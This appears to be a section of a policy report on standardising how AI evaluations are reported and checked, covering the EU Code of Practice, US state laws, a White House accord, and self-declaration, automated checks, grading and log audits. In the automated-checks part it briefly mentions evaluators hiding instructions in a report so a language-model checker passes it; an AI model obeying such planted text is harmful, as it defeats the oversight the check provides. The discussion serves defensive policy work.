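One more sentence in the draft clause, requiring the seller to attach a completed form for every evaluation it cites in its bid, would improve reporting considerably. A false answer on the form could then be a breach of contract. The public might still learn little, since GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it would publish its own assessments. The draft clause also lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". People will disagree about whether that is a sensible test, but a reporting standard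 can stay neutral by requiring the same details for tests on any subject.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's legal text is the most detailed on what a report should contain. The AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

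A developer that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- how the developer ran each evaluation, with its tasks and scoring
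- how the developer elicited the model's abilities
- how scores compare with human baselines (where applicable), across model versions and across settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had

The random samples are an excellent idea because the developer can't pick flattering ones without breaking the rule, but five is a small number. If a scoring fault affects one answer in ten, five samples have a 41% chance of including an affected answer, and a reader would need 29 for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

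#### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 mostly sets standards for conducting evaluations. It requires them to be rigorous, which it defines by three qualities. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free of errors in method. External validity means the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

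The Code's glossary lists ways a developer might demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, it could use measures such as large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of training data. For external validity, it could document how the test differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it could give the AI Office its data and code, or show that outsiders have successfully repeated the evaluation. But the glossary introduces these examples with "may be shown by", so a developer could omit any of them and argue that it had shown rigour in another way.

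The appendix sets firmer requirements for elicitation and staffing. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They must give evaluators enough time, and under the Code 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or a genuine search finds nobody.

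The table compares the Code with the proposed core and statistical items. The matching is a judgement.

| Item in the proposed standard | What the Code requires in the model report |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Why the developer accepts the risk, what would overturn that reasoning, and how it decided to proceed |
| Construct and argument | No specific entry, though the developer must ensure external validity |
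| Model, access and reasoning | The released versions and comparisons between versions, but not reasoning effort by name |
| Harness, tools, prompts and budgets | A general description of how the developer ran the test |
| Elicitation and attempts | How the developer elicited the model, but not the number of attempts |
| Benchmark version, contamination and defects | A description of the test, with contamination checks only as an example |
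| Evaluator, funding and conflicts | Evaluators' access and resources and the reasons for choosing an outside evaluator, but not funding |
| Departures and unreported runs | All relevant results, but no advance plan or list of changes |
| Scores and uncertainty | Scoring and comparisons, with sample size and significance only as examples |

Two developers could therefore both satisfy Measure 7.3 with descriptions that nobody could compare. The Code allows for a standard that would prevent this. Its recitals recognise that developers may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, and its glossary lists "technical model evaluation standards" among the ways to show reproducibility. The AI Office could say in guidance that it will accept a completed form as the description of an evaluation. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025)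 already groups practices for uplift studies and benchmarks under the Code's three qualities, and some of these practices concern documentation.

Better reports to the AI Office would not automatically reach anyone else. Under the Code, developers publish only a summary with high-level results, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### State laws in the US

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion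 in damage, in a single incident.

The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no standard for the summaries. A developer could plausibly comply by writing: "We tested the model for help with biological weapons. It stayed below our threshold. One outside organisation ran some of the tests." The law encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require them. It does require a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework, so the developer would have to take some position on a recognised reporting standard.

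New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to make developers' claims easier to verify. Software can compare these summaries only if developers use the same fields, which a standard could define.

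Illinois requires each large developer to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, rather than checking evaluation scores. If a framework commits the developer only to testing for hacking skill before each release, an auditor could confirm that the tests took place without asking how many runs the developer left out. If the framework commits the developer to reports that follow a named standard, the auditor has much more specific requirements to check.

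California passed two more laws in September 2026 about the people who check compliance. Under the first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to hire one, but an audit that follows a standard identified under the law can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm. This may give developers some reason to pay for an audit.

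The second measure, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register from 2029 if they check the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It also bars people taking part in an audit from negotiating for a job with the audited company. That rule would have applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was discussing a job, if the assessment had counted as a covered audit. Many safety evaluations probably won't count, because they test a model rather than a company's legal compliance.

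| Law | What it specifies about evaluations or audits | Where a reporting standard could fit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, results and third-party involvement | As a best practice that the developer's framework adopts |
| New York RAISE Act | Transparency reports similar to California's | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar summaries, in machine-readable form, and yearly audits from 2028 | As the shared format, and as a commitment that auditors can check |
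| California SB 813 | A yearly summary of each verification organisation's standards and methods | Among the standards that the state agency must consider |
| California AB 1405 | An audit report with scope, results, remedies, the company's adherence to its own safety rules, limitations and a signed statement | As one of the "widely recognized industry standards" that auditors must follow where these exist |

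AB 1405 has the most detailed list of report items of the five. Its entry on limitations is particularly good because it requires auditors to disclose material gaps in their evidence or access. But the report goes to the audited company, which the law does not require to publish it.

SB 53 and similar laws on developers' reports concern catastrophic risk, and the EU Code concerns systemic risk. A misleading mathematics score would usually fall outside all of them, so leaderboards and buyers will matter more for capability evaluations.

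### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

An external auditor could still be valuable, but only if the companies and their auditors agree on what to check. If each company writes its own criteria, a clean audit could mean something different for each of the six. The signatories could avoid this by naming the same reporting standard in their instructions to auditors. They could also commit to the standard in the frameworks that state law requires them to publish and follow. In Illinois, the yearly audit would then probably cover that commitment.

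### Four ways to check a report

Suppose the fictional company that tested Model X ran the whole coding benchmark five times at the "high" setting and scored 56%, 57%, 57%, 58% and 60%. It reports only the 60% and writes on the form that it made one attempt per task and left out no runs. How likely is anyone to find out?

#### Self-declaration

A company can sign the form without anyone checking its answers. This takes an hour or two and doesn't directly detect false answers, but it can deter lying where the law punishes it. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A developer that hid the worst runs of a bioweapons test would therefore be taking a legal risk, while hiding bad runs of a coding test would usually risk its reputation.

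#### Automated checks

Software can confirm within seconds that every field is filled in and that the score matches the published per-task results. Model X's report would pass these checks because 60% is the correct score for the run the company chose to publish.

Language models can also read the answers, and *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well. Luo and colleagues used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether the papers on 41 medical trials of AI systems reported each of the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to CONSORT for such trials. They then compared the models' judgments with those in an earlier review by human experts.

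The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the reviewers on 86.5% of items, or about one and a half disagreements per paper. The worst agreed on 61.9%. Agreement also varied greatly by item. On the criteria for including or excluding input data, the six models averaged 48.8%, about chance level. In one case, GPT-4 quoted the age limits for patients when the right answer was the minimum resolution for images.

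The models also did poorly on the item about the AI system's version, because many papers gave its development date instead. A form would avoid some of this trouble, because a box that accepts only a version identifier is easier to check than a 12-page paper that might mention the version anywhere.

The human judgments used as the benchmark were also imperfect. When Luo and colleagues judged the same trials, their agreement with the earlier reviewers had a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore have been the reviewers' errors. The models date from early 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Luo and colleagues still recommend human supervision, which seems right when an evaluator could lose a contract over a failed check.

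Evaluators could learn to word their reports to pass automated checks. For example, "The harness follows standard practice and full details were considered" contains the expected words but no information. An evaluator might also hide instructions in the document for the language model to pass it. Automated checks are best used to return incomplete forms quickly, before a person reviews them.

#### Independent grading

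A human grader would reject that sentence about the harness and might ask why the company tried only one run. But a grader who reads only the report cannot discover that the company did four other runs.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation rules in the EU Code's Appendix 3.2. For instance, it records where a developer reported changing the computing budget in hacking tests. This is useful for comparing what companies disclose, but a blank entry could mean that a company did the work and described it only to the AI Office.

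Evaluators can get a better grade by choosing a lenient grader, or by submitting drafts to several graders and publishing the best verdict. The standard's host could prevent both by assigning graders at random and recording every submission. Two graders should also grade some of the same reports independently, because careful graders can disagree, as the kappa of 0.65 shows.

#### Audit against logs

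An auditor who compares the form with the company's records could find all five runs. The company used the model through the developer's API, so its bills would show roughly five times as many tokens as one run needs. This check works even if the company deletes the other logs.

Compliance is harder to check when a developer tests its own model, because no outside firm bills it for the tests. The developer could also use a separate system for tests that might give unwelcome results, and leave that system out of the audit. An auditor would need access to the developer's records of computer use and should choose which runs to examine, because a random sample is better evidence than one the developer recommends. Deposited plans help too, because the auditor can ask about any plan that never led to a report.

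Auditors can check a random sample of reports rather than all of them. Suppose a developer publishes 50 evaluation reports in a year and five contain false answers. An auditor who checks five at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one false report. Checking ten raises the chance to 69%. Those odds would worry most companies, as long as the auditor can publish its findings.

### What checking costs small evaluators

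A university group might publish 12 evaluations a year. The figures below are rough guesses at the extra work, not measurements.

| Check | Work per report | Work per year |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | 2 hours | 3 days |
| Automated check and corrections | 30 minutes | 1 day |
| Grading by two people | 8 hours | 12 days |
| Audit against logs | 5 days | 60 days |

Sixty days of work would be a minor burden for a large developer, but it would take about a quarter of one person's working year at the university group. Registration could also cost auditors money, because AB 1405 allows yearly fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. A flat fee would be hardest on small, independent organisations.

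The EU Code lets small companies give less detail in their model reports. That is reasonable for a document that covers a developer's entire approach to risk. For individual evaluations, it would be better to require the same core information from everyone and vary how thoroughly someone checks it. Readers need to know the harness and the number of runs whatever the evaluator's size.

Three levels would be enough:

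| Level | What has happened | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The evaluator signed a complete form, and software found no blanks or contradictions | Research papers and early findings |
| Reviewed | Independent graders also read every answer | Leaderboard entries and government bids |
| Audited | An auditor also compared the answers with records that the auditor chose | Safety results that a developer relies on to release a model |

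The level depends on how people use the result, so the university group could publish all 12 evaluations as "declared". If a developer later relied on one of them to justify a release, the developer should pay for the audit, preferably through a pooled fund.

Companies will be tempted to use the labels as advertising. Readers could take "audited" to mean "safe", even though a model might fail an audited test badly. The label should therefore include what the auditor checked, as in "Audited: number of runs, settings and scoring match the records". A developer might also pay to audit its most flattering result and leave the worrying ones at "declared". So that readers can see this, the model report should list every safety evaluation with its level, including those nobody outside the company has checked.
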